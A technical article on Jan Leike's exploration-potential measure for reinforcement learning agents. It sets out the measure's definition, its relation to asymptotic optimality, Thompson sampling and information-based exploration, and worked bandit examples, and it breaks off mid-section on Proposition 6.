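# Exploration potential: Jan Leike's measure of how much a learning agent still has to explore

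## The problem: an agent can stop exploring too early

Exploration potential measures how far a learning agent is from knowing the value of every course of action that might be best. The agent can compute it from its own beliefs. Jan Leike proposed the measure in *Exploration Potential* (2016) for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

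Every such program has to divide its time between exploitation, taking the actions that look best so far, and exploration, trying others that might prove better. Exploring lowers the reward it gets now, but exploring too little can lose it far more reward over time, because an agent that settles early into a mediocre routine may never find out that something else works better.

Leike wrote the paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, while finishing a doctorate at the Australian National University. The first version appeared in September 2016 and a revised one on 21 November, eight days before the date on the thesis's declaration. The paper cites the thesis for one of its assumptions, but no chapter of the thesis draws on the paper, and its list of publications and concluding chapter don't mention it. Still, the thesis is the best source on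 the problem the paper addresses.

### The setting

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) studies an agent that at each step takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. The history, h, is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy maps each history to probabilities for the next action. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor.

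The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a countable environment class, usually an infinite one, and the theory assumes that the true environment, μ, is somewhere in that class. This is a weak assumption if the class is large, as with the class of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Each candidate ν starts with a positive prior weight w(ν), and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior weight:

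w(ν|h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ρ) · ρ(h), with the sum running over all candidates ρ.

Here ν(h) is the probability of the observations and rewards in h under ν, given the agent's actions. One wrong prediction reduces a deterministic candidate's weight to zero but only lowers a stochastic candidate's weight. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the average of all candidates, weighted by the agent's beliefs.

The value V(π, ν, h) of a policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under the usual geometric discounting, with a factor γ below 1, it equals (1 − γ) times the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards that follow h. V∗(ν, h) is the highest value any policy can achieve. Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has to look. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after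 which at most a fraction ε of the discount weight remains. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 22 steps.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the latest observation contains everything relevant, and that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike makes none of these assumptions, so a wrong action may do damage that no later action can repair.

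### What a Bayesian agent learns, and what it doesn't

A natural way to act under uncertainty about the environment is to maximise value in the mixture ξ. A policy that does this is called Bayes-optimal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical model of general intelligence. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent with Solomonoff's prior, which gives each environment a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Simple environments therefore start out more probable. AIXI is incomputable, but it lets researchers study how an agent should act separately from how to compute its actions.

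A Bayes-optimal agent does explore, whenever its beliefs imply that the information is worth the cost. It also learns something definite. Whatever policy π it follows, the difference

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. This is on-policy value convergence. It holds because the mixture contains μ with positive weight, so the mixture can never give an event less than w(μ) times its true probability. A predictor with that property eventually forecasts its own future stream of observations and rewards correctly, and correct forecasts of rewards yield correct values. The guarantee extends beyond Bayesian mixtures; Leike derives it also for an agent that picks the single environment with the best trade-off between simplicity and fit.

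The weakness is in the words "whatever policy it follows", because the agent learns the value of its own behaviour but may learn nothing about behaviour it never tries. In a small example that follows from the definitions, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability 0.05 to its being 1. With γ = 0.9, trying the unknown action once and then doing whatever is best has a value of 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.45 = 0.4775. Never trying it has a value of 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value is always exactly right, but its beliefs never change, and if the unknown action in fact gives 1, the agent forgoes half of the available reward for ever.

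### Asymptotic optimality

That agent was acting sensibly on its beliefs, which is why a standard is needed that does not depend on the prior. Asymptotic optimality is such a standard: in every environment of the class, the value of the agent's policy must converge to the best achievable value. Call the difference V∗(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) the shortfall. Histories are random, so "converge" can mean several things:

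- Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected shortfall goes to zero. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, this amounts to saying that the probability of a shortfall above any fixed size goes to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the shortfall over all steps so far (its Cesàro average) goes to zero with probability 1.

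The strong form implies both the weak form and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. An agent can satisfy either one and still make infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a bad mistake to approach zero, while the weak form requires the fraction of time the agent spends making them to approach zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak forms and proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

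None of the three forms constrains how an agent performs over any finite period, so an agent could waste its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike nevertheless concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only objective and non-trivial criterion for this setting. The main alternatives don't meet both conditions. Pareto optimality, for example, is trivial in any class that includes all computable environments. It requires that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and every policy in such a class meets that requirement.

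### How Bayes-optimal agents get stuck

The small case above relied on a pessimistic prior, but in a large enough class of environments the problem can arise under any positive prior. Laurent Orseau showed this in work from 2010 and 2013, which Leike restates. If a class includes all computable environments, then for every positive prior over it, the class contains an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value at every step from some time on. AIXI is one such agent.

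The proof begins with an environment μ in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 and the other, exploratory action leads to a long run of zero rewards. A run that starts at time t lasts long enough to use up all but 1/t of the discount weight. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often. Each time it started exploring, its policy would have a value of at most 1/t, so by on-policy value convergence the agent's own estimate of that value would also have to approach zero. But μ is deterministic and always predicts the history correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Collecting 1/2 forever therefore has a value of at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture, and the agent's estimate for its optimal policy can't be lower than that. So the agent must explore for the last time at some time t₀. Now replace μ with an environment that is identical until t₀ but in which the exploratory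 action afterwards leads to reward 1. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it keeps collecting 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The argument relies on environments that can change after staying the same for arbitrarily long, and Bayes-optimal agents can do better in narrower classes. Hutter showed that they are strongly asymptotically optimal in finite-state Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to any state, provided the effective horizon grows without limit. This result does not hold if the horizon is bounded.

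The agent fails because of its prior, and the dogmatic prior shows how badly a prior can mislead it. This prior is built from any computable deterministic policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. Every environment ν gets a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The copies together receive 1 − ε of the prior weight, and the original mixture keeps ε. While the agent follows π, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so no evidence shifts weight between them. Deviating is worth at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε. Hence, as long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

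Leike applies this to predicting a sequence of bits, with reward 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns 1/3 on average, less than it would get by tossing a coin. Only an agent with a one-step horizon avoids this problem, because it doesn't take future punishment into account.

The dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as one nobody would choose, because Solomonoff's prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and it is hard to say which computers are natural. One could require that the chosen machine be able to imitate a reference machine with a short translation program, but the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 meets this requirement with a translation of 7 bits. Requiring a short translation in the other direction would be stricter, since that program has to contain the policy π. As Leike points out,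 though, either rule only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. The dogmatic prior complements Orseau's theorem, which constructs a bad environment for any prior. It can hold the agent to a bad policy in almost any environment, provided the policy keeps yielding some reward.

### Why exploration can never end

An example in the thesis gives a necessary condition for avoiding this problem. The class consists of an environment ν∞ and an infinite sequence of environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … In all of them, the agent can stay where it is and collect ε/2 per step, or walk down a corridor that is one ε-effective horizon long. The corridor never leads anywhere in ν∞, but in νₖ a door at its end unlocks at time k, and the reward behind it is 1.

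The agent has to walk the full length to find out whether the door is open. If it finds the door locked at time t, it rules out every νₖ with k up to t, but infinitely many candidates remain, so it has to keep going back. If the door is open and the agent stays put, it gets ε/2 and misses a value of at least ε. If the true environment is ν∞, it loses a reward of ε/2 on each trip. The agent cannot be certain of avoiding both losses, so the definition of asymptotic optimality matters a great deal here.

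The length of the expeditions matters as much as their recurrence. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the corridor takes 22 steps. An agent that mostly stays put and picks the exploratory action at random one time in twenty has a probability of 0.05²², or about 2 in 10²⁹, of taking it 22 times in a row. This kind of random exploration, called ε-greedy, is common in practice. Leike concludes that agents should explore for a whole effective horizon at a time.

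### Agents that explore enough

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent already worked this way, exploring in recurring phases. A phase that starts at time t lasts log t steps. Under geometric discounting the effective horizon is constant, so the phases eventually become longer than the horizon. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments.

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, handles random environments too. It adds an exploration rule to a Bayes-optimal agent, based on information gain, which is the reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs about which environment is true. When some policy's expected information gain exceeds a threshold εₜ, which shrinks towards zero, the agent follows the most informative policy for a full εₜ-effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again.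 BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon, divided by εₜ, grows more slowly than t.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, needs no separate exploration rule. The agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for an effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that this method is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, with no condition on how the horizon grows.

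The intuition is easiest to see in deterministic environments. Drawing a candidate is harmless if its optimal policy also does well in μ. Candidates that predict more reward than μ can give lose weight when the agent acts on them, because the agent then receives less reward than predicted. Candidates that predict too little reward may keep their weight when the agent acts on them, since μ may match their predictions along their own cautious policies. They lose weight when the agent draws a good candidate and gets more reward than they allow. In random environments, a run of bad luck can look like a refutation, and the actual proof uses a different argument.

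Thompson sampling does not achieve the strong form. In a counterexample from Leike's thesis, the agent occasionally samples an environment that leads it down a useless path. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to the sampled policy and takes the second step too. It loses at least (γ − γ²)/2 in value each time, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often.

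Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed this defect three years later. Their agent, Inq, plans informative expeditions of every length m, but at each step it decides afresh, at random, whether to take the next step of one. The probability is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expedition's expected information gain. Every expedition therefore keeps some chance of completion while it still promises information, and the agent is never locked into one. Because the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded, meaning that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Geometric discounting satisfies this. (Cohen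 and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the proof they cite establishes optimality in mean, and Leike's thesis leaves the weak form open.)

BayesExp and Inq both seek information about the environment, whether or not it is relevant to reward. Thompson sampling explores only by following policies that are optimal in some candidate environment, and exploration potential has the same restriction.

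### When to stop exploring

A more direct idea is to explore first and then switch to the Bayes-optimal policy. A theorem by Hutter supports this. Suppose an exploring policy generates the history, and on that history some sequence of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable value in every candidate environment at once. Then the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best achievable value in μ on the same history. This is because no policy has a smaller posterior-weighted average shortfall than the Bayes-optimal one, and μ's posterior weight does not shrink to zero. So the problem with Bayes-optimal agents is that they can fail to observe enough, even though they use informative data well when they have it.

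To exploit this, Leike considers an agent that maximises information gain until some time t and then switches to the Bayes-optimal policy. The first phase makes its value estimates accurate for all policies, not just the one it follows. In a class like the one with the corridor, a single switch could not be final, and the agent would have to keep checking whether it knows enough. It should switch when the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment μ is close enough to V∗(μ, h). The agent cannot check this because it does not know μ, but it can compute its exploration potential without knowing μ.

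## How exploration potential is defined and computed

After a history h, an agent's exploration potential is

EP(h) = Σ w(ν|h) · |V∗(ν, h) − V̂(π∗(ν), h)|,

with the sum running over all candidates ν in the environment class. Here π∗(ν) is the policy that is optimal in ν, V∗(ν, h) is the value it achieves there, and V̂(π∗(ν), h) is the agent's own estimate of that policy's value.

To compute one term, the agent assumes that ν is the true environment and finds the best policy for it. It then compares what this policy would earn in ν with what the agent currently expects it to earn, given its uncertainty about the environment. A large gap means that if ν is true, the agent misjudges the value of the policy it should follow. The agent multiplies the absolute value of the gap by its probability for ν, so candidates that the evidence has made improbable contribute little. The absolute value prevents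 overestimates in some candidates from cancelling underestimates in others.

Leike allows any estimate V̂ that has on-policy value convergence. For an agent that uses the Bayesian mixture, the estimate is the average of the policy's value over all candidates:

V̂(π, h) = Σ w(ρ|h) · V(π, ρ, h).

With n candidate environments, such an agent has to solve n planning problems and then evaluate each of the n resulting policies in all n environments. In an infinite class, it can leave out candidates whose posterior weights add up to some small δ, which changes the result by at most 2δ. When computing the posterior itself requires too much computation, Leike suggests estimating the sum from a few randomly generated environments.

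Exploration potential requires values on a fixed scale. The formula for value printed in Leike's paper lacks the factor γ^(−t), which would restart the discounting at the current step t. Without this factor, every value would shrink towards zero over time, and so would exploration potential, even if the agent learned nothing. Leike must mean the normalised value from his thesis, because he says in the paper that values lie between 0 and 1.

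### What the number depends on

Since the posterior weights sum to 1 and values lie between 0 and 1, exploration potential does too. For a Bayesian mixture, a tighter bound follows from the definition. The estimate for π∗(ν) already includes the policy's value in ν itself, with weight w(ν|h), so the error for ν can't exceed 1 − w(ν|h). Hence

EP(h) ≤ 1 − Σ w(ν|h)².

An agent that is certain of its environment has an exploration potential of zero. The potential can also be zero when the agent is still very uncertain, if the uncertainty doesn't affect the value of any policy that might be best.

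The formula doesn't include the true environment μ or the agent's future policy, but its value depends on the prior and the estimate V̂. If the earlier agent, which never tries its unknown action, assigns probability p to that action always yielding a reward of 1, its exploration potential is p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 for the earlier value of p, 0.05, and about 0.001 for p = 0.001, although the agent has explored no more in the second case. A low value can therefore come from a confident prior as well as from thorough exploration. Exploration potential can also increase with new evidence, for example to 0.25 if the evidence raises p from 0.05 to 0.5.

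### An example with three arms

The simplest test cases are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and what an arm pays does not depend on earlier choices. Suppose that arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B always pays 1, with probability 0.1, or always 0, with probability 0.9. Arm C always pays 0.1 or always 0.2, which are equally likely whatever B pays. That makes four candidate environments:

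| B pays | C pays | Weight | Optimal policy | Its value | Agent's estimate | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | always B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | always B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Exploration potential is the sum of the last column, 0.09. The agent learns C's reward by pulling C, but exploration potential stays at 0.09 because C is never the best arm. Pulling B reduces it to 0, whatever B's reward is, even though the agent still knows nothing about C.

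Ranking by information gain gives the opposite order. Pulling C yields 1 bit, because its two possible payments are equally likely. Pulling B yields only 0.47 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure what B pays. With only one pull, an agent seeking information would choose C. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) worked out how an agent should act if its only goal is to learn about its environment as quickly as possible. They showed that expected gains add up over successive steps, so an agent can plan for information as it would for reward. With two pulls, it could collect all 1.47 bits.

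A Bayes-optimal agent never pulls C. Trying B once and then keeping the better of A and B has a value of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · γ · 0.5, which exceeds the 0.5 from staying with A only if the discount factor γ is greater than 8/9. If γ is lower, the agent stays with A and its exploration potential remains at 0.09 forever, even though it estimates the value of its own policy exactly.

The figure of 0.09 depends on how an optimal policy is defined. "Always B" means pulling B even after it has paid 0, although B never pays 0 in the environments where it is best. Another policy tries B and returns to A if B pays 0. This policy earns just as much where B pays 1, but with γ = 0.9 the agent would estimate its value at 0.505 instead of 0.1, and exploration potential would be only about 0.05. Leike's thesis excludes this second policy by requiring an optimal policy to be optimal after every history, including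 those that can't occur in its environment. Leike's formula for bandits also assumes that the optimal policy always pulls the environment's best arm.

### Information about the best policy

Leike illustrates the difference from information gain with a bandit whose three arms pay normally distributed rewards with means 0.6, 0.5 and −1. The example is only illustrative, because the theory requires rewards between 0 and 1. If all three arms' rewards have the same variance, a pull of any arm is equally informative about that arm's mean. An agent that maximises information gain therefore keeps dividing its pulls evenly, so the number of times it pulls the third arm grows linearly with time. A few pulls are enough to rule that arm out, and good bandit strategies pull an inferior arm a number of times that grows only logarithmically. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first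 two arms.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) had already excluded irrelevant information, using a measure that counts only what an action reveals about which action is optimal. In one of its examples, a shop can display any selection of n products, and the customer takes the best one on display. The reward is 1 for the customer's favourite product, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Displaying everything is always optimal, so learning the customer's ranking cannot increase the reward. But if the agent running the shop gets a large enough bonus for information about the full ranking, then after learning the customer's favourite product it will withhold it to find out which comes second. Information about the optimal action is zero from the start, and so is exploration potential, because the agent already knows that displaying everything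 has a value of 1.

In the three-arm example, this measure is also zero for C, and it is 0.47 bits for B. Unlike exploration potential, it doesn't reflect how much reward is at stake. Suppose again that A's reward is 0.5, and that B's is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Learning B's reward provides 1 bit of information. If B's reward is instead equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.49, learning it still provides 1 bit, although choosing the wrong arm would lose almost no reward. Exploration potential is 0.25 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

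Russo and Van Roy's agent also takes reward into account when it chooses an action. It sets its action probabilities to minimise its squared expected regret divided by its expected information gain about the optimal action. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally. In the three-arm example, the agent would pull B with probability 1/8 and A with probability 7/8 at every step until it has seen B's reward, and it would never pull C. The randomness is essential because pulling A doesn't change the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs alone determined its action, it would either try B immediately or never.

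Another example shows how an agent guided by exploration potential differs from one using Thompson sampling. One of K ordinary arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An additional arm gives at most 1/2, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary arm gives 1. Thompson sampling never pulls the additional arm, because that arm isn't optimal in any candidate environment, so it has to try the ordinary arms one by one. With K = 10, exploration potential starts at 0.9. Pulling an ordinary arm lowers it to 0.8 on average, and pulling the additional arm lowers it to 0. The definition limits which policies' values the agent has to know, but the agent can take any action to learn them.

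In the second version of his paper, from September 2016, Leike wrote that exploration potential was, to his knowledge, the first exploration criterion that is both necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality. He withdrew this claim in the third version, from November, and credited earlier work on information about the optimal policy by Russo and Van Roy and by Reddy, Vergassola and Celani (*Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation*, 2016).

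That description only partly fits the work of Reddy and colleagues, which compares two strategies that gather different information. Info-id gathers information about which arm is best, and Info-p about the best arm's average reward. An agent needs to know only which arm is best to act well, yet Info-id performs badly because telling two arms apart as fast as possible requires pulling both at a steady rate. For arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that Info-id spends about 48% of its pulls on the worse arm, so its regret grows linearly.

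Info-p mostly pulls the better arm, because this sharpens its estimate of the highest mean. It returns to the other arm only to check that the arms' apparent order isn't due to chance. To leading order, the number of these checks after n pulls is ln n divided by 0.044, or roughly 300 in the first million pulls. Reddy and colleagues show that this growth rate matches the Lai–Robbins bound, the slowest growth that a strategy with reliably low regret can achieve.

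Exploration potential is closer to Info-p. If arm A pays 0.5 and arm B is equally likely to pay 0.6 or 0.8, B is better either way, so there is no information to gain about which arm to choose. Exploration potential is still 0.1 because the agent doesn't know how much B will pay. This uncertainty is harmless, since a greedy agent pulls B anyway and learns how much it pays.

Leike considers a variant of the definition that would ignore such harmless uncertainty. It replaces the agent's estimate with the value, in ν, of the policy the agent will actually follow. If that policy is to pull B, this variant is zero in the case just described. However, the agent has to predict its own future policy to compute it, and if the agent also uses the result to choose its actions, the definition becomes circular. Another variant compares V∗(ν, h) with the agent's highest estimate for any policy. The agent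 then doesn't have to evaluate each candidate's optimal policy separately, but it still needs a posterior over the environment class. With this variant, one of Leike's two main results also requires an additional assumption.

### Exploration judged by evidence alone

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge exploration by the evidence a policy collects, regardless of reward. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone can use a history produced by A to imitate the histories B would have produced from the start. They must be able to match the correct probabilities as closely as they like, given a long enough history from A, without knowing which candidate environment is true. If the reverse is impossible, A strictly dominates B.

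Viteri and colleagues apply this test to intrinsic rewards, which designers give an agent for things such as novelty, surprise or learning. They ask whether a policy that maximises such a reward can be strictly dominated. In their main example, an alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never. The agent's first action is an irrevocable choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, and keeping the display, which shows random digits and colours that reveal nothing. It can hear the alarm either way. An agent that skips inspection never fully makes up for it, since after any finite period of silence the alarm may still ring later or not at all.

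Several common rewards favour the display:

- A bonus for rarely seen observations does so over any fixed period of 64 steps or more.
- Rewards for observations that are hard to predict do so at every discount factor below 1.
- Empowerment, which rewards the agent's influence over what it will observe, does so at every discount factor below 1 and also as a long-run average.

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better, but the result depends on how each reward measures a change and how the rewards add up over time. Information gain is one such reward. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in the posterior weights, the Absolute reward sums their absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in their square roots. Viteri and colleagues tested all four on the alarm and on a problem with four unknown bits, where the agent chooses between seeing all four bits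 at once and seeing three of them one at a time and never the fourth.

| Reward | Alarm, undiscounted | Alarm, discounted | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, Brier | fails: all policies tie | succeeds | succeeds, with or without discounting |
| Hellinger, Absolute | succeeds | succeeds | fails without discounting and for γ of 0.9 or more |

On the alarm, information gain and the Brier reward also succeed over any fixed finite period. They fail only when the agent adds up the reward over an infinite future without discounting, because the alarm signal alone eventually removes all uncertainty on average. Every policy then collects the same total of 2 bits, including those that skip inspection. The Hellinger and Absolute rewards fail on the four bits because several small changes in belief can earn more than one large change. Without discounting, the Absolute reward is 3 for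 seeing three bits in turn and 1.875 for seeing all four at once.

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and the undiscounted Brier reward always rank a strictly dominating policy above the one it dominates, provided the environment class is finite and every candidate has a positive prior weight. The guarantee doesn't extend to discounted totals. With γ = 0.4, an agent would prefer learning one bit now to waiting one step to learn both that bit and another, because the two delayed bits are worth only 0.8.

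An agent can reduce its exploration potential to zero and still fail this test. In the three-arm example, an agent that pulls B once and then keeps pulling the better of A and B has an exploration potential of zero. But a policy that also pulls C once strictly dominates the agent's policy, because no results from A and B can reveal C's reward.

They can disagree even where reward does depend on the unknown facts. In the alarm example, the sum of squared posterior weights tends to 1 on average under every policy. By the bound given earlier, exploration potential therefore tends to zero on average, whatever rewards are assigned to the observations and even if the agent skips inspection. Exploration potential averages over the agent's beliefs, so environments in which the alarm rings very late eventually have almost no weight. The test by Viteri and colleagues requires the imitation to work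 equally well in all of them. The test also compares policies from the start, so an opportunity that the agent has lost still counts against the agent. Exploration potential covers only what policies can earn from the current history onwards.

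## What it means for exploration potential to reach zero

Leike claims that an agent learns to act optimally in the limit if and only if its exploration potential converges to zero. The paper proves the two directions separately, and each needs an extra condition. Low exploration potential leads to good actions only if the agent acts on what it has learned. The converse holds only if no candidate environment has different policies that tie for best or come arbitrarily close to tying.

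### From low exploration potential to good actions

Proposition 3 of the paper concerns the greedy policy, g, which is the policy with the highest estimated value. For an agent with a Bayesian mixture, g is the Bayes-optimal policy. Its loss in the true environment μ is V∗(μ, h) − V(g, μ, h), which is the sum of three differences:

- V∗(μ, h) − V̂(π∗(μ), h), the agent's error about the policy that is optimal in μ
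- V̂(π∗(μ), h) − V̂(g, h), the gap between its estimates for that policy and for g
- V̂(g, h) − V(g, μ, h), its error about g

No policy has a higher estimate than g, so the gap between the two estimates is never positive, and leaving it out can only raise the total. The error about π∗(μ), multiplied by w(μ|h), is one of the terms that make up exploration potential. Since none of the other terms is negative, this error is at most EP(h)/w(μ|h). Hence

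V∗(μ, h) − V(g, μ, h) ≤ [V̂(g, h) − V(g, μ, h)] + EP(h)/w(μ|h).

In the earlier example without arm C, A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 1, but the agent assigns only probability 0.1 to B giving 1. If γ is below 8/9, the greedy policy always pulls A and loses 0.5. The agent knows A's reward, so its error about g is zero, and the bound is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. The bound exceeds the loss by 0.4, which is the difference between the agent's estimates for always pulling A (0.5) and always pulling B (0.1). The derivation left out this difference.

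The bound divides by w(μ|h), the posterior weight of the true environment, so it would be useless if that weight could shrink to zero. By Bayes' rule, w(μ)/w(μ|h) equals ξ(h)/μ(h). While μ generates the observations, the expected value of this ratio after the next step is never higher than its current value. A non-negative random quantity with this property converges to a finite number with probability 1, so w(μ|h) almost surely stays above some positive number. The argument comes from Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, which used it to show that Bayes-optimal agents succeed wherever success is possible. The same property of the ratio implies that the probability of μ's weight ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 in 100.

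Even so, the bound can be very loose. In the earlier example without the additional arm, one of ten arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0. While k arms could still be the one that pays, exploration potential is 1 − 1/k and the true environment has weight 1/k, so EP(h)/w(μ|h) is k − 1. No loss can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the agent knows which arm pays.

### Being able to act optimally

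An agent that alternates between A and B forever learns B's reward on its second pull. Its exploration potential then drops to zero and stays there. But if B's reward is 1, the agent averages only 0.75 per step and never improves. More generally, pulling all the arms of a bandit in rotation drives exploration potential to zero but never becomes optimal. An exploration potential of zero therefore means that the agent could act optimally by switching to the greedy policy, even if it never switches. So Leike combines a policy that drives exploration potential to zero with a gradual switch to the greedy policy.

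A difficulty remains for the general estimates that Leike allows. On-policy value convergence removes the agent's error about g only while the agent follows g, but following g may keep exploration potential from falling. If the agent explores instead, its estimate for g may be wrong. In a contrived example, one arm gives reward 0 in every candidate environment, but the agent estimates its value as 1 until it tries it. Exploration potential can be zero before the agent has tried this arm, because the arm is never optimal, but the greedy policy pulls it.

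With a Bayesian mixture this can't happen, and a simpler bound follows from the definitions:

w(μ|h) · [V∗(μ, h) − V(g, μ, h)]
≤ Σ w(ν|h) · [V∗(ν, h) − V(g, ν, h)]
= Σ w(ν|h) · V∗(ν, h) − V(g, ξ, h)
≤ Σ w(ν|h) · [V∗(ν, h) − V(π∗(ν), ξ, h)]
≤ EP(h).

The left-hand side is one term of the sum below it, and the greedy policy g can't have a negative loss in any candidate, so the sum is at least as large as the left-hand side. The equality holds because a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates. Since g has the highest value in the mixture, replacing it with another policy can't shrink the difference. Taking absolute values gives exploration potential.

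The chain begins like the proof in Leike's thesis that a Bayes-optimal policy does well on a history that a good explorer generated. That proof, which goes back to Hutter's 2002 paper, compares g with a single policy that is nearly optimal in every candidate. Exploration potential instead evaluates each candidate's own optimal policy in the mixture, so no single policy has to do well in all of them.

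The bound no longer includes the agent's error about g. It also holds after any history, whatever policy produced it, and doesn't require anything to converge.

The sum in the second line is the expected greedy loss, the loss the agent should expect, given its beliefs, if it switches to g now instead of being told which environment is true. For arms A and B it is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.05, and dividing by the true environment's weight of 0.1 gives 0.5, the actual loss. In the case with ten arms and γ = 0.9, the expected greedy loss is 0.35 at the start, while exploration potential is 0.9. The two differ because the greedy policy would try the arms one after another until it found the one that gives reward, whereas the policies in the definition of exploration potential each stick to a single arm.

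### When to switch

An agent that explores first and exploits later can use its exploration potential to decide when to switch. If the potential is 0.01, the agent's expected loss from switching now is at most 0.01, and its probability of losing more than 0.1 is at most 0.1.

These guarantees are relative to the agent's beliefs. The one for the true environment μ depends on w(μ|h), and the agent doesn't know which candidate is μ, so it isn't safe to stop exploring at a fixed threshold. In the earlier example with p = 0.001, an agent that stops exploring once its exploration potential is below 0.01 never tries the unknown action. If that action's reward is in fact 1, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. A threshold that shrinks towards zero, like the one BayesExp applies to information gain, would eventually make the agent try it.

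How the agent phases out exploration also affects which kind of optimality it achieves. In an example from Leike's thesis, two arms give average rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent pulls the worse one exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The average shortfall goes to zero, but at each of those steps the shortfall is at least 1 − γ, or 0.1 for γ = 0.9. If the agent instead explores at step t with probability 1/t, it still explores infinitely often, but the shortfall itself goes to zero, because a policy's value averages over the agent's own future random choices. With γ = 0.9, exploration after step t lowers the value by at most 10/t. Single random pulls are enough in a bandit, but in general environments the agent has to phase out whole expeditions, as Inq does.

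The bound for the true environment also depends on the class being countable. Leike's experiments use Bernoulli bandits, in which every pull gives a reward of 1 or 0 and an arm's probability of giving 1 can be any number between 0 and 1. In such a continuous class, each environment has posterior weight zero, so the bound reduces to 0 ≤ EP(h). Only the bound on the expected greedy loss remains informative, with an integral replacing the sum.

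Hutter's 2002 paper handles a similar problem by restricting the class to environments with rational or computable probabilities, which can approximate all the others arbitrarily closely. According to the paper, most of its results also extend to continuous classes under mild conditions. For Bernoulli bandits, the posterior weight of a small neighbourhood of μ can replace w(μ|h), because bandits with similar arms give every policy similar values.

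### From good actions to low exploration potential

Proposition 6 covers the other direction. If a policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean, and each candidate has what Leike calls a strongly unique optimal policy, then exploration potential converges to zero in probability, whichever candidate is true.

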